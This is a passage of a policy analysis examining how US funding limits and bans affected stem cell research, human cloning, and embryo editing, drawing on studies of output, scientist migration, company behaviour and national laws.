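*The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* used a weighted mix of other states to estimate how many stem cell papers California would have produced without the programme. California produced 20% more than this estimate, and the average quality of its papers hardly changed. Georgia Tech's *State funding boosts stem cell research in California, other states* (2015), which describes a study of four state programmes, reports that the share of papers also rose in California and Connecticut.

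Some of California's gain may have come at other states' expense. Vakili and colleagues found that output followed similar paths in states with and without their own programmes until about 2007, then rose in the states that had begun funding early and fell in those that offered nothing. If scientists or projects moved to California from the states used for comparison, the 20% overstates what the money added to the country's research. The USC Schaeffer Center's *The Economic Case for Public Investment in Stem Cell Research* estimates that the programme created more than 56,000 jobs and added about $10 billion to California's economy, but some of those gains may also have come from other states.

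Under the US federal system, a state that disagreed with the federal funding limits could pay for the research itself, so its scientists didn't have to emigrate to do it. Most countries could not offer their scientists this option.

### Companies

The policy did not restrict companies, so any effect on them had to be indirect. Huang and Jong (2014) argue in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* that companies depend on public research for ideas, trained staff and help with technical problems. If the government withdraws, managers and investors may lose confidence in the whole field.

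The evidence comes from a commercial database of treatments in development. In 2002, American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into trials or pre-clinical testing, and foreign companies moved 5. In 2005, American companies moved 10 and foreign companies 24. By 2006, American companies led again. Investment seems to have moved rapidly out of the US and back.

But 2002 was an unusually good year for American companies and 2005 an unusually bad one. Huang and Jong also give the number of projects that began in each of four longer periods, and the annual averages here follow from those totals:

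| Projects begun | US total | US per year | Foreign total | Foreign per year | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 41 | 10 | 19 | 5 | 68% |
| 2001–2003 | 52 | 17 | 27 | 9 | 66% |
| 2004–2008 | 106 | 21 | 107 | 21 | 50% |
| 2009–2011 | 52 | 17 | 79 | 26 | 40% |

American companies started more projects each year after the policy than before it. Their share of the world total fell, but it barely changed in the first three years and fell further after Obama lifted the limit. That pattern looks more like an industry spreading around the world than a response to American funding rules. The study has no unrestricted American industry for comparison, so it can't rule out that American companies would have grown even faster without the policy, or that some other shock affected American biotechnology.

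"Cell therapy" also covers much more than embryonic stem cells. About 43% of the projects used the patient's own cells, which the policy did not restrict. Huang and Jong take the wider decline as a sign that the damage spread to related research, but the decline could equally have had another cause.

Two of their other results are weaker than they appear. Among projects that began in 2001–03, 92% of American ones failed, compared with 85% of foreign ones. With 52 American projects, this is a difference of about four failures, though it becomes statistically significant once they adjust for the characteristics of the companies and trials. American universities' share of licensing and other deals in cell therapy fell from 16% in 1998–2000 to 10% in 2001–03. But the total number of deals rose from 63 to 107, so the universities made about 10 deals in the first period and 11 in the second.

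*Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), the later journal version, covers 570 projects and treats each one as an option that a company can start, delay or abandon. Huang and Jong again find that American companies started fewer projects and dropped more of them when public funding became uncertain, and that this reversed when the outlook improved, as the theory of waiting predicts. In Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019), Jong links the recovery to the repeal in 2009, but the 2014 paper says American companies were back in the lead by 2006 and credits state programmes. Those programmes had made very few grants by then, so if they caused the recovery, companies must have been responding to the promise of funding.

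Public funding plausibly reassures private investors, and Jong reports that companies prefer fields where the outlook for such funding is good. The data are consistent with a short pause in American projects around 2005, but they don't show that private capital moved abroad because of the policy.

### Scientists

Many people expected an exodus of stem cell scientists from the United States. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, left for Britain in 2001 and blamed political uncertainty, though he had decided to leave before Bush announced the policy. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* describes a survey in which American stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical researchers to have received job offers, especially from abroad.

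In late 2005 Levine asked 1,033 American stem cell scientists about their plans, and 365 gave usable answers. A few months later he put similar questions to biologists in less controversial fields. Among heads of research groups, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21% of the other biologists. For scientists who worked with human embryonic stem cells, being in a state with restrictive laws added 1.2 points to the likelihood of leaving, on a ten-point scale.

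Many stem cell scientists hoped to move to California rather than abroad, and they were far more likely than other biologists to name it among their three preferred states. In *State stem cell policy and the geographic preferences of scientists*, Levine (2012) confirms that permissive state policies strongly predicted where these scientists wanted to work, at least in the field's early years. But when he asked group leaders in the earlier survey for the single most important factor in a move, 37% chose good collaborators and only 15% chose state funding.

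Verginer and Riccaboni (2021), in *Stem cell legislation and its impact on the geographic preferences*, used the addresses on scientists' papers to track their moves between 1998 and 2008. Researchers who worked on human embryonic stem cells changed cities about as often as other life scientists. Among those who moved, the proportion who went abroad jumped in 2003 and fell back the next year. The jump was statistically significant compared with other stem cell researchers, but not compared with life scientists in general. The proportion also dropped significantly in 1999, two years before the policy, which suggests that such swings happened by chance in a group this small. Verginer and Riccaboni found no conclusive evidence of an exodus.

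California attracted researchers for a while. Of the embryonic stem cell researchers who moved to a new city, about 5% chose California in 2003 and 12% in 2006. The figure then fell back to about 7%, the normal rate for life scientists. The increase was already significant in 2005, before California had made any grants. Scientists in California also became less likely to leave. The numbers were small, but the timing fits Proposition 71 better than it fits any general trend.

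Few specialists moved abroad to do restricted work, although the theory suggested they would. Emigrating was one of the more expensive ways to get around the rule, and most did not need to, because they received new funding or could work with foreign colleagues from home.

However, the address data show only where committed researchers went. Verginer and Riccaboni identified embryonic stem cell researchers by their publications on the subject, so the study can't count people who gave up or never started, such as a graduate student who chose another field in 2002 because she saw no future in this one.

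A later survey gives some idea of how many researchers might give up. In August 2010 a federal judge temporarily halted government funding for embryonic stem cell research, including research that Obama's policy allowed. According to California Healthline's *Survey*, of 370 researchers who answered questions about the halt, 50 were delaying their plans for such research, 34 were shifting away from doing it in future, and 44 thought uncertainty about policy was impeding further research. More researchers were delaying than shifting away, as one would expect if they thought the money might return. Even so, 9% were shifting away after an interruption that turned out to be short.

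### From a funding bar to a criminal ban

Under the Bush policy, American scientists could still seek money from donors or state governments, or work with colleagues abroad. A national law that made the research itself a crime would have ruled out the first two options and could have ruled out the third. The recovery at Harvard and other rich universities is therefore poor evidence that a field can recover from a ban. It is also poor evidence about whether a ban would cause scientists to emigrate, because scientists who could lawfully continue their research at home had no need to leave.

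Companies could also develop a treatment with their own money and sell it in the US if regulators approved it. A ban would have taken away their home market, so we can't tell from their response to the funding limits how many would have moved abroad, changed products or closed under a ban. From 2006, biologists also learned to reprogram adult cells to behave much like embryonic ones, which would have made it easier to stop using embryos under either a funding limit or a ban.

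Some American states went further than the federal government. Louisiana, for example, outlawed the use or destruction of embryos for any purpose. The effects of these bans are hard to measure, because few specialists worked in the states that imposed them. Furman and colleagues point out that the states best placed to do the research generally did not restrict it.

The remaining evidence is the comparison between countries. Constrained countries did much less embryonic stem cell research than their other biology research would predict. This suggests that legal limits on research can hold a field back for a decade, at least where the public supports them. But even a strict national rule did not end all participation. Although Germany prohibited the derivation of new lines and Sweden permitted it, Moon and Cho found that German scientists contributed to derivation research about as much as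 Swedish scientists did, because the Germans worked with colleagues abroad.

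## Case histories: human cloning with and without a ban

In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. They used nuclear transfer, replacing the nucleus of a sheep's egg with the nucleus of a mammary cell, and put the resulting embryo in a surrogate ewe. The method had worked once in 277 attempts, but governments around the world rushed to ban human cloning, or to point out that they had already banned it, as Greely (2020) recalls in *Human reproductive cloning*.

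Nearly 30 years later, nobody has cloned a person, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026). Most countries never banned human cloning, and nobody has cloned a person there either, so the bans may not be the reason.

### National bans and the failed treaty

Counts of the bans are old and don't agree. A 2007 United Nations University report put the number at more than 50 countries, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, gives about 46 in *Human Cloning Policies* and about 60 in *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*. A fair estimate is 50 to 60, or less than a third of the world's countries.

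The number of countries with a ban depends partly on what counts as one. In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed 30 countries and found seven with no legislation, but warned that these seven could still have rules. In China, for example, no statute covered cloning, but ministries prohibited reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning.

France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 to negotiate a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Every government agreed with the aim, according to VOA's *UN Approves Non-Binding Resolution on Cloning*, but they could not agree on research cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) explains that some governments feared that a treaty against reproductive cloning alone would amount to approval of research cloning. Others wanted to pursue research cloning and would not sign a treaty that banned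 both. In 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79 to put the matter off for two years.

In March 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration against human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Several countries immediately said they would ignore it. UNESCO, the UN agency for science and culture, considered a binding convention from 2008 to 2011 but dropped the idea. The Council of Europe has a binding protocol, but Langlois reports that only 23 of its 47 members had ratified it.

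### The United States without a federal ban

The same disagreement has kept the US Congress from passing a ban. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* (2015) traces the attempts, which began within days of the news about Dolly. Republicans mostly wanted to outlaw both kinds of cloning, while Democrats mostly wanted to outlaw only the reproductive kind. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2007 the House rejected a ban on reproductive cloning alone by 213 votes to 204.

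Congress considered several bills to ban human cloning in 1998, after a Chicago physicist, Richard Seed, said he would clone a human. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Human Cloning* (2006), medical organisations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed the legislation, and Congress did not enact it. These opponents were already organised, although an early ban should meet little lobbying. Nobody had yet made a cloned human embryo, but scientists and companies already hoped to use the technique in medicine.

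The states filled part of the gap. By 2015 seven states had banned both kinds of cloning and ten had banned only the reproductive kind, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015). More than half the states had no law on cloning. In February 2026 Alabama's House voted to make cloning a felony, and the bill's sponsor called it "proactive", according to Knowles' *Alabama House passes bill to outlaw human cloning* (2026). The bill was in a Senate committee in March, according to BillTrack50's *HB111* (2026).

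The United States offers a rough comparison with countries that passed national bans. It had a large biotechnology industry and many private fertility clinics, and most states had no law against reproductive cloning, yet no cloning industry formed. Louisiana is a smaller test case, because its ban on reproductive cloning expired in 2003. Nobody is known to have tried to clone a person there since.

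However, Americans were not free to clone people. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the boards that review research on human subjects that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, which it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The National Research Council's *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002) notes that some lawyers doubted whether the FDA had this power, but a clinic would have had to go to court to find out. The states with bans included California and Massachusetts, two centres of American biotechnology.

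There are no cloned babies in countries with or without a ban, so a difference-in-differences calculation gives an effect of zero, whether the bans were useless or would have stopped an industry that nobody could yet start. Researchers therefore can't use this history to measure how well the bans work, but they can use it to test two more general claims. The first is that only a statute can keep an industry from forming, which the American case contradicts. The second is that banned work always moves to wherever it is legal. More than 100 countries had no ban, and no cloning industry is known to have formed in any of them.

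### People who said they would clone a human

A few people said they would clone humans, and some of them went abroad. The best-documented move was by Clonaid, which the Raëlians, a religious sect, founded in 1997. Its laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, closed soon after the FDA investigated in April 2001. Greely writes that Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas. In December 2002 it announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 clones. It never allowed independent tests of the children, and few people believe the claims.

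In April 2002 Severino Antinori, a fertility specialist in Rome, said that three women were pregnant with clones, two in Russia and one in an unnamed Islamic state. His former partner, Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist at the University of Kentucky, disputed this. In January 2004 Zavos announced that he had placed a cloned embryo in a woman's uterus, and two weeks later he said the pregnancy had failed. Neither man ever produced evidence of a cloned birth. Seed, the physicist whose plans had alarmed Congress, seems never to have acted on them.

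Three people from groups that planned to clone humans also spoke at the National Research Council's workshop. They had private money, and the Council expected them to work outside the United States. This is a kind of displacement, but there is no good evidence that any of these groups could clone a person, and no major investors or leading scientists are known to have followed them. Measuring activity by press announcements would therefore have overstated how much cloning work was happening offshore.

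### Rival explanations

Until 2013, technical failure is enough to explain why nobody had cloned a human. When scientists put adult nuclei into human eggs, the eggs divided a few times and stopped. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon produced cloned human embryos that survived long enough to yield stem cells. Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer in January 2018. The 16 years between Dolly and the Oregon embryos therefore provide almost no evidence about whether bans work, because nobody could have cloned a human even without a ban.

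The odds of success are still discouraging. Greely reports that the Chinese team got six pregnancies and two live births from about 80 cloned embryos. If human cloning worked equally well, each birth would take about 40 embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. The monkeys were also cloned from fetal cells, as Futurism notes, whereas copying an adult or a dead child would require cells from a person already born.

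The National Research Council warned that many defects in cloned animals appeared late in pregnancy or after birth, and that existing genetic tests would miss the main kinds of error. These dangers are the same with or without a ban, and they would deter most doctors. But the people who wanted to clone humans told the Council that animal results did not apply to humans, and that patients could choose to take the risk.

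Weak demand is harder to test as an explanation for the absence of human cloning. Greely thinks that grieving parents, and billionaires who hope to live forever, might still want clones. Companies already sell clones of pets and livestock, though the markets are small. Most infertile couples have other options, such as donated eggs or sperm. Weak demand could easily explain why there is no human cloning industry, but it explains the lack of attempts less well, since one rich customer could pay for one. A ban also makes demand harder to observe, because clinics can't advertise and count the replies.

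Scientists' own disapproval probably mattered a good deal. Lorenzi's *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* reports that 63 science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning while defending research cloning. First Things' *Sound and “Ethical” Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing* records that when Zavos later made new claims, Professor Surani, one of his critics, accused him of ignoring a "universally-accepted ban". Most countries had no such law. Surani was describing a professional norm, which he said scientists had adopted because most cloned animal embryos were abnormal.

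A norm of this kind can influence scientists in countries with no statute, since they may still want to publish and work with colleagues elsewhere. Laws may have strengthened the norm, but they didn't create it. Governments acted so quickly after Dolly because the idea of human clones already shocked people.

The FDA's warnings are much closer to a ban, and the closure of Clonaid's American laboratory suggests they had some effect. The effect of the law is also hard to separate from the effect of fearing a future statute. Investors in 2001 had just seen the House pass a criminal ban and could not know that the Senate would never vote on it. The House bill would also have prohibited imports of any product made from a cloned embryo, so a company that moved abroad could have lost its American customers anyway.

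The timing suggests that the law is not the whole explanation. Greely observes that cloning laws changed little over the two decades before 2020. Yet several people promised to clone a human around 2000, when it was impossible, and Greely found nobody who had announced such a plan since 2013, when it had become more feasible. He calls the absence of would-be cloners "a real mystery". One possibility is that gene editing offered ambitious scientists something newer. They may also have been deterred when a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui, who had produced babies with edited genes, but he was sentenced only at the end of 2019, when there had already been no known announcements for six years.

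### Research cloning

Research cloning is a better test of what restrictions do, because respected scientists wanted to do it and the rules differed from place to place.

| Place | Rules on research cloning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Explicitly legal from 2005 | A company made embryos of four to six cells in 2001, then stopped in 2004 |
| Britain | Legal with a licence from 2001 | A Newcastle team made a cloned embryo in 2005 but had reported no stem cells by July 2006 |
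| South Korea | Legal | Hwang Woo Suk claimed success in 2004 and 2005, but had faked his results |
| California | Legal, with state funding approved in 2004 | A San Francisco team stopped for lack of success and resumed in 2006 |
| Oregon | No cloning law and no state funding programme | Mitalipov's team obtained stem cells from cloned embryos in 2013 |

In November 2001, Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts company, announced that it had made the world's first cloned human embryos. It had put nuclei from adult cells into 19 eggs. Seven began to divide, but none got far enough to produce stem cells. Michael West, the company's chief executive, soon commented on a Senate bill that could make such experiments a crime. Cohen's *Cloning at the Capitol* reports that he wanted Congress to decide on the basis of facts.

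Advanced Cell Technology suspended its cloning work in 2004 for lack of money. Fear of a ban may have deterred investors, but so may the company's poor results or Hwang's claim in South Korea that February that he had already succeeded. The company and the San Francisco team both announced in May 2006 that they would resume, four months after investigators in Seoul declared Hwang's results fabricated. Supporters of a federal ban had reintroduced their bill by then, so a reduced legal threat is unlikely to explain the return. The timing of the suspension and the return better fits the announcement and collapse of Hwang's claims.

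Those claims had also looked like a clear case of research moving to a more permissive country. In late 2005 Hwang's group announced plans to work with American and British laboratories. The plans collapsed about a month later, when one of Hwang's co-authors accused him of ethical misconduct.

The real breakthrough came in the United States, although the federal government would not fund it. Mitalipov's human cloning work built on his years of research on monkeys, which used more than 15,000 monkey eggs. The National Institutes of Health could fund monkey cloning research, and The New Atlantis reports that the agency made more than three dozen grants for it between 1991 and 2004. So American policy withheld money from human cloning while supporting research that helped make it possible.

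Rules about eggs may have mattered as much as rules about cloning. Mitalipov's laboratory in Oregon paid women up to $5,000 for eggs. Harvard allowed its scientists to cover only the donors' medical expenses, and took more than two and a half years to approve their project, in a process involving eight boards and committees at five institutions. California funded stem cell research generously but forbade researchers to pay for eggs, so its publicly funded laboratories could not even use the cells from Oregon. Oregon, which had no policy on this research, succeeded before Britain and California, which had explicitly welcomed it.

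### Reprogrammed cells and cloned pets

By 2013 many scientists no longer needed cloned embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka had used several genes to make ordinary mouse cells behave like embryonic stem cells, and the following year he and James Thomson each did the same with human cells. Research cloning had appealed to medicine mainly because it might produce tissue that a patient's immune system would accept. Reprogrammed cells might also do this, without eggs or embryos.

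The shift from embryos to reprogramming is substitution, but it's less clear that restrictions caused it. One reason to think they did is that reprogramming avoided the political as well as the technical problems of using embryos. The theory of induced innovation would also predict that researchers would look for alternatives once embryos became harder to use.

On the other hand, reprogramming is so much simpler than cloning that scientists would have had good reason to switch even if every country had funded research cloning generously. The idea also came partly from cloning, because Dolly had shown that an adult cell's nucleus could return to an embryonic state. Mitalipov's team, which faced no state ban, kept working on cloning for years after reprogramming appeared. A stronger test would compare how quickly scientists switched in strict and permissive countries. Without that comparison,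 it seems most likely that restrictions sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

Reprogrammed cells also can't yet do everything people hoped to get from cloning. In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". Landymore (2026) explains in *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* that Johnson had actually obtained a supply of his own reprogrammed cells, and that scientists still have no reliable way to grow organs from them.

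Animal cloning is even weaker evidence of substitution. Several companies clone dogs and livestock, and a champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years. But Dolly was a farm animal, and companies had reason to clone valuable livestock whether or not human cloning was banned. Animal cloning also doesn't serve people who want a child. It may make human cloning easier, since the companies say their methods are becoming safer and more effective. If so, a legal business is gradually removing one of the main practical obstacles to human cloning, even where human cloning is banned.

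### Bodies without brains

Some investors have recently shown interest in work closer to human cloning. In 2022 the Israeli company Renewal Bio proposed making embryo-stage copies of people as a source of tissue (Regalado, 2022, *This startup wants to copy you into an embryo for organ harvesting*). In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) discussed growing "bodyoids", human or animal bodies that could never be conscious, for research and transplants. They described the ethical concerns about human bodyoids as substantial.

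In March 2026 a California company, R3 Bio, said it had raised money to develop brainless monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing. Its investors included the billionaire Tim Draper and the Singapore fund Immortal Dragons. *MIT Technology Review* then reported that the founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" as spare bodies for people. According to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*, the magazine cited a 2023 letter signed by Schloendorn about "body replacement cloning". R3 Bio called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false".

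Established scientists were unimpressed. NDTV's *Silicon Valley Startup Wants To Grow 'Headless Humans' To Replace Animal Testing* reports that Jose Cibelli, lead author on Advanced Cell Technology's 2001 paper, asked how anyone could demonstrate safety when "trying to create an abnormal human". The Harvard geneticist George Church thought a whole body without a brain would not be very useful.

So money has gone into research close to what the ban covers, in a state that has outlawed reproductive cloning since 1997. Nobody has shown that any of it paid for human cloning. R3 Bio's denial suggests that a company still can't risk being associated with cloning people, although the reason could be public disgust rather than the law.

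Whether existing bans would cover such bodies depends on their wording. California's law forbids creating a human fetus that is genetically almost identical to a person already born, which would seem to include a brainless fetus. Missouri and Illinois instead forbid placing a cloned embryo in a uterus, so a body grown in an artificial womb might be legal there. Iowa's law also covers a "substitute for a woman's uterus". Many other laws define cloning as nuclear transfer and might not cover an embryo made from reprogrammed cells. Canada avoided that problem in 2004 when it forbade people to create a human clone "by using any technique".

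## Company and laboratory records: editing human embryos

Germline editing is a better test of early bans than human cloning, because somebody has done it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. No other such birth is publicly known, but in 2025 several American companies said they were working towards one, including one that had raised about $30 million.

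Laboratories publish their experiments and name their funders, and start-ups tend to advertise their plans. Researchers can therefore trace funding sources, scientists and locations separately, although there are too few of each for statistical analysis.

### What the rules forbid

Most of the rules forbid pregnancies with edited embryos but don't restrict laboratory experiments. The oldest international rule is Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 1997. It allows people to alter the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of any descendants. About 30 countries have ratified the treaty. Britain and Germany have not, but both have their own laws against such pregnancies. Fifteen years after the treaty, CRISPR, a tool that cuts a chosen stretch of DNA, made editing cheap and easy. A Council of Europe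 committee then re-examined the article and recommended no change.

In December 2015, eight months after scientists in Guangzhou reported the first edits of human embryos, the US Congress blocked clinical trials that would implant them. The FDA treats an edited embryo intended for implantation as an experimental product, so a clinic has to apply to the agency before starting a trial. Normally the trial may begin 30 days after the application unless the agency objects. Congress added a rider to the FDA's spending law that forbids the agency to consider such applications and treats any that arrive as never received, so the 30 days can't run out. This effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* explains.

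The rider expires with each spending law, so the ban is never much more than a year from expiring, but Congress has always renewed it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft, and the full committee soon put it back. It is hard to guess how long investors expect the ban to last, which matters because a ban that looks temporary encourages them to wait.

American scientists can edit human embryos in the laboratory, but not with federal money. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars federal funding for most of this work, and the National Institutes of Health said in 2015 that it would not fund any gene editing in human embryos.

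China had a weaker rule when He Jiankui did his experiment. Guidelines from 2003 barred fertility clinics from using genetically altered embryos, but the criminal code did not mention such embryos. He Jiankui forged ethics documents and went ahead. A court convicted him of illegal medical practice at the end of 2019 and sentenced him to three years in prison. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China, with a sentence of up to seven years in the worst cases.

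| Country | Pregnancy from an edited embryo | Laboratory editing | Public money for laboratory editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA may not review applications | Legal under federal law | No federal money |
| Britain | Illegal | Legal with a licence | Yes |
| China | Specific crime since 2021 | Legal under ethics rules | Yes |

In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), the best count of national rules, Françoise Baylis and colleagues looked for policies in 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. Five of these allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted such pregnancies. Far fewer countries had a policy on laboratory editing, which 23 prohibited and 11 explicitly allowed. The count includes guidelines as well as statutes, so the number of criminal bans is smaller. Even so, more countries seem to restrict germline editing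 than human cloning.

Scientists have also called for moratoria, which are not binding unless governments or professional bodies adopt them. In March 2019, a few months after He's announcement, 18 scientists and ethicists proposed in *Nature* that countries agree not to allow pregnancies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Governments never jointly agreed to this. In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year halt. Undark quotes their estimate that the research needed to understand the risks would "take much more than a decade".

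One of the three, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, represents companies that develop treatments for existing patients. These companies lose little from a halt to embryo editing, and a scandal over edited babies could damage their business. BIO was in a similar position when it supported a ban on reproductive cloning.

Patent holders also restrict embryo editing through their licences. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licenses two of the newer editing methods, base editing and prime editing. It told Undark that its written licences "prohibit any use for human germline modification", although universities don't need a written licence for their own research. A company could therefore find a government that allows embryo editing and still lack permission to use the best tools.

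### Laboratories

The main published experiments come from three countries:

| Reported | Place | Experiment | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Sun Yat-sen University, Guangzhou | First edits of human embryos, using ones that could not have become babies | Chinese government grants |
| 2017 | Oregon Health & Science University | Attempt to correct a mutation that causes heart disease | No US federal money |
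| 2017 | Francis Crick Institute, London | Disabling a gene called OCT4 to see what it does | British public and charitable money |
| 2020 | Columbia University, New York | Attempt to correct a mutation that causes blindness | No US federal money |
| June 2026 | University of Cambridge | Disabling a gene called NANOG with base editing | Wellcome, the Medical Research Council and Cancer Research UK |
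| September 2026 | Columbia University | Base editing of a cholesterol gene and two haemoglobin genes | A Czech institute's technology transfer office, then its foundation |

American policy changed who paid for this research more clearly than where it took place. IOCB Prague, a Czech chemistry institute, reports in *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that its technology transfer office paid for the first two years of the latest Columbia project, and then its foundation took over. The paper's lead scientist, Štěpán Jeřábek, works for both Columbia and the institute. European money and a European scientist thus went to New York, where the US government would not pay for the experiment but did not forbid it.

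In Britain, this kind of work is closer to ordinary public science. The University of Cambridge team had a licence from the national fertility regulator and used embryos, eggs and sperm that patients had donated after fertility treatment. They kept the embryos for no more than six and a half days. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis* (Bower and colleagues, 2026), they reported that without the NANOG gene an embryo could not form the cells that become the body. The British and American teams published in the same journal within about three months of each other, so the funding bar has not kept American scientists from working at the forefront of the field.

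That standard is easy to meet, though. Two university laboratories have done most of the published American work, and a good laboratory needs only one generous donor. Nobody has compared embryo editing with a similar unrestricted field, as Furman and colleagues did for stem cells, so it is unknown how many American laboratories would have taken up the subject with federal grants.

The experiments also show how badly the tools worked for most of the decade. In 2020 the Columbia team, led by Dieter Egli, fertilised healthy eggs with sperm that carried the mutation for blindness and used CRISPR to cut it out. They hoped each embryo would repair the gap by copying the healthy version of the gene. About half failed to do so, and some lost the whole chromosome, as Zimmer (2026) recounts in *The New York Times*. The procedure would have been dangerous then, whether or not the law allowed clinics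 to offer it.

Base editing, which dates from 2016, nicks one strand of the DNA instead of cutting both. When the Columbia team first posted its results in June 2026, Zimmer reported that the team had found none of the extensive damage it had seen with CRISPR. In the published version, large deletions did occur, though much less often than with CRISPR, according to Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. Base editing also made changes elsewhere in the genome, and some embryos became mosaics, mixtures of cells with different edits.

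Mosaics are especially hard for a clinic to detect, because doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those cells may carry the right edit when others don't. Egli concluded that it is "currently not possible" to use the method safely in patients, and expects his results to discourage anyone from trying. Fyodor Urnov, a geneticist at Berkeley, told Zimmer that the team was giving "baby improvers" a how-to manual. Both could be right, since the paper gives clinics a reason to wait but also identifies the problems a determined company would have to solve. As with animal cloning, legal research is making the banned use easier.

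### Companies

Private companies were late to pursue embryo editing for clinical use. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, who spent six years on embryo editing in Oregon, told Undark he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take it to the clinic until "suddenly, in 2025, there are more than one". Manhattan Project, which soon changed its name to Manhattan Genomics, announced such plans in August 2025, almost ten years after Congress passed the rider. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to do so publicly.

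| Company | Known money and backers | Places considered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio, California, founded around the end of 2023 | Raising money in June 2025 | Próspera, Honduras, for trials of gene editing in adults | Closed in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York, announced in August 2025 | No known sum | Wanted US law changed | Stopped work at the end of 2025; founder announced the closure in March 2026 |
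| Preventive, San Francisco, in the news from October 2025 | About $30 million; Sam Altman and his husband, Brian Armstrong | United Arab Emirates | Still pursuing its plans in May 2026 |
| Origin Genomics, New York, launched in March 2026 | No known sum | United States only | Testing its method on cells in September 2026 |

Preventive is the most important of the four because it has the most money. *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025), an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company was working towards the birth of a child from an edited embryo and had been searching for places that allow the procedure. According to the article, its executives had privately said that a couple with a genetic disease was interested. The company describes its aim more cautiously, as finding out whether the newest tools can safely correct serious genetic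 conditions. The places it reportedly considered include the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the Baylis survey whose bans allow exceptions.

Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a team could implant edited embryos in another country and, with good funding, might manage it in 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio was interested in running experiments on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical trials. Because that interest concerned adults, it is weaker evidence that embryo editing was about to move abroad.

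None of the four companies is known to have moved its embryo research out of the United States. They had little reason to, because privately funded laboratory editing is legal there and only the last step, the pregnancy, has to happen elsewhere. A company can stay near its investors and scientists for years and put off moving until it has something to offer. The absence of offshore clinics today is therefore weak evidence that none will open once the tools work.

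Moving that last step abroad would probably cost little. A company that develops a drug abroad still needs permission to sell it to Americans, but would-be parents can fly to a foreign clinic and come home pregnant. A fertility clinic might therefore reach nearly all of its market from abroad.

Scientists have so far moved between employers more than between countries. Mikhalchenko left his Oregon university in June 2025 to help start a biotechnology company, e184 Repro. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at the same university, kept her post and became an adviser to Preventive, whose team also includes one of the inventors of prime editing. This fits what happened in stem cell research, where few specialists emigrated, because they could continue their work at home with money from other funders.

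Some founders would prefer to change the law or find a way around it. Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the rider and the bar on federal funding. Its co-founder Cathy Tie then started Origin Genomics. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, she sees a possible route in state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use treatments that the FDA has not approved. These laws probably would not protect a clinic from federal action, and the Center calls the plan an end-run around the federal prohibitions. These efforts amount to much less lobbying than an established industry could afford.

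### Mitochondrial replacement

A related technique did move abroad. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have a few genes of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. Faults in these genes can be fatal. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria, either before or after fertilisation. The child has DNA from three people, and a girl would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so the US rider also covers this technique.

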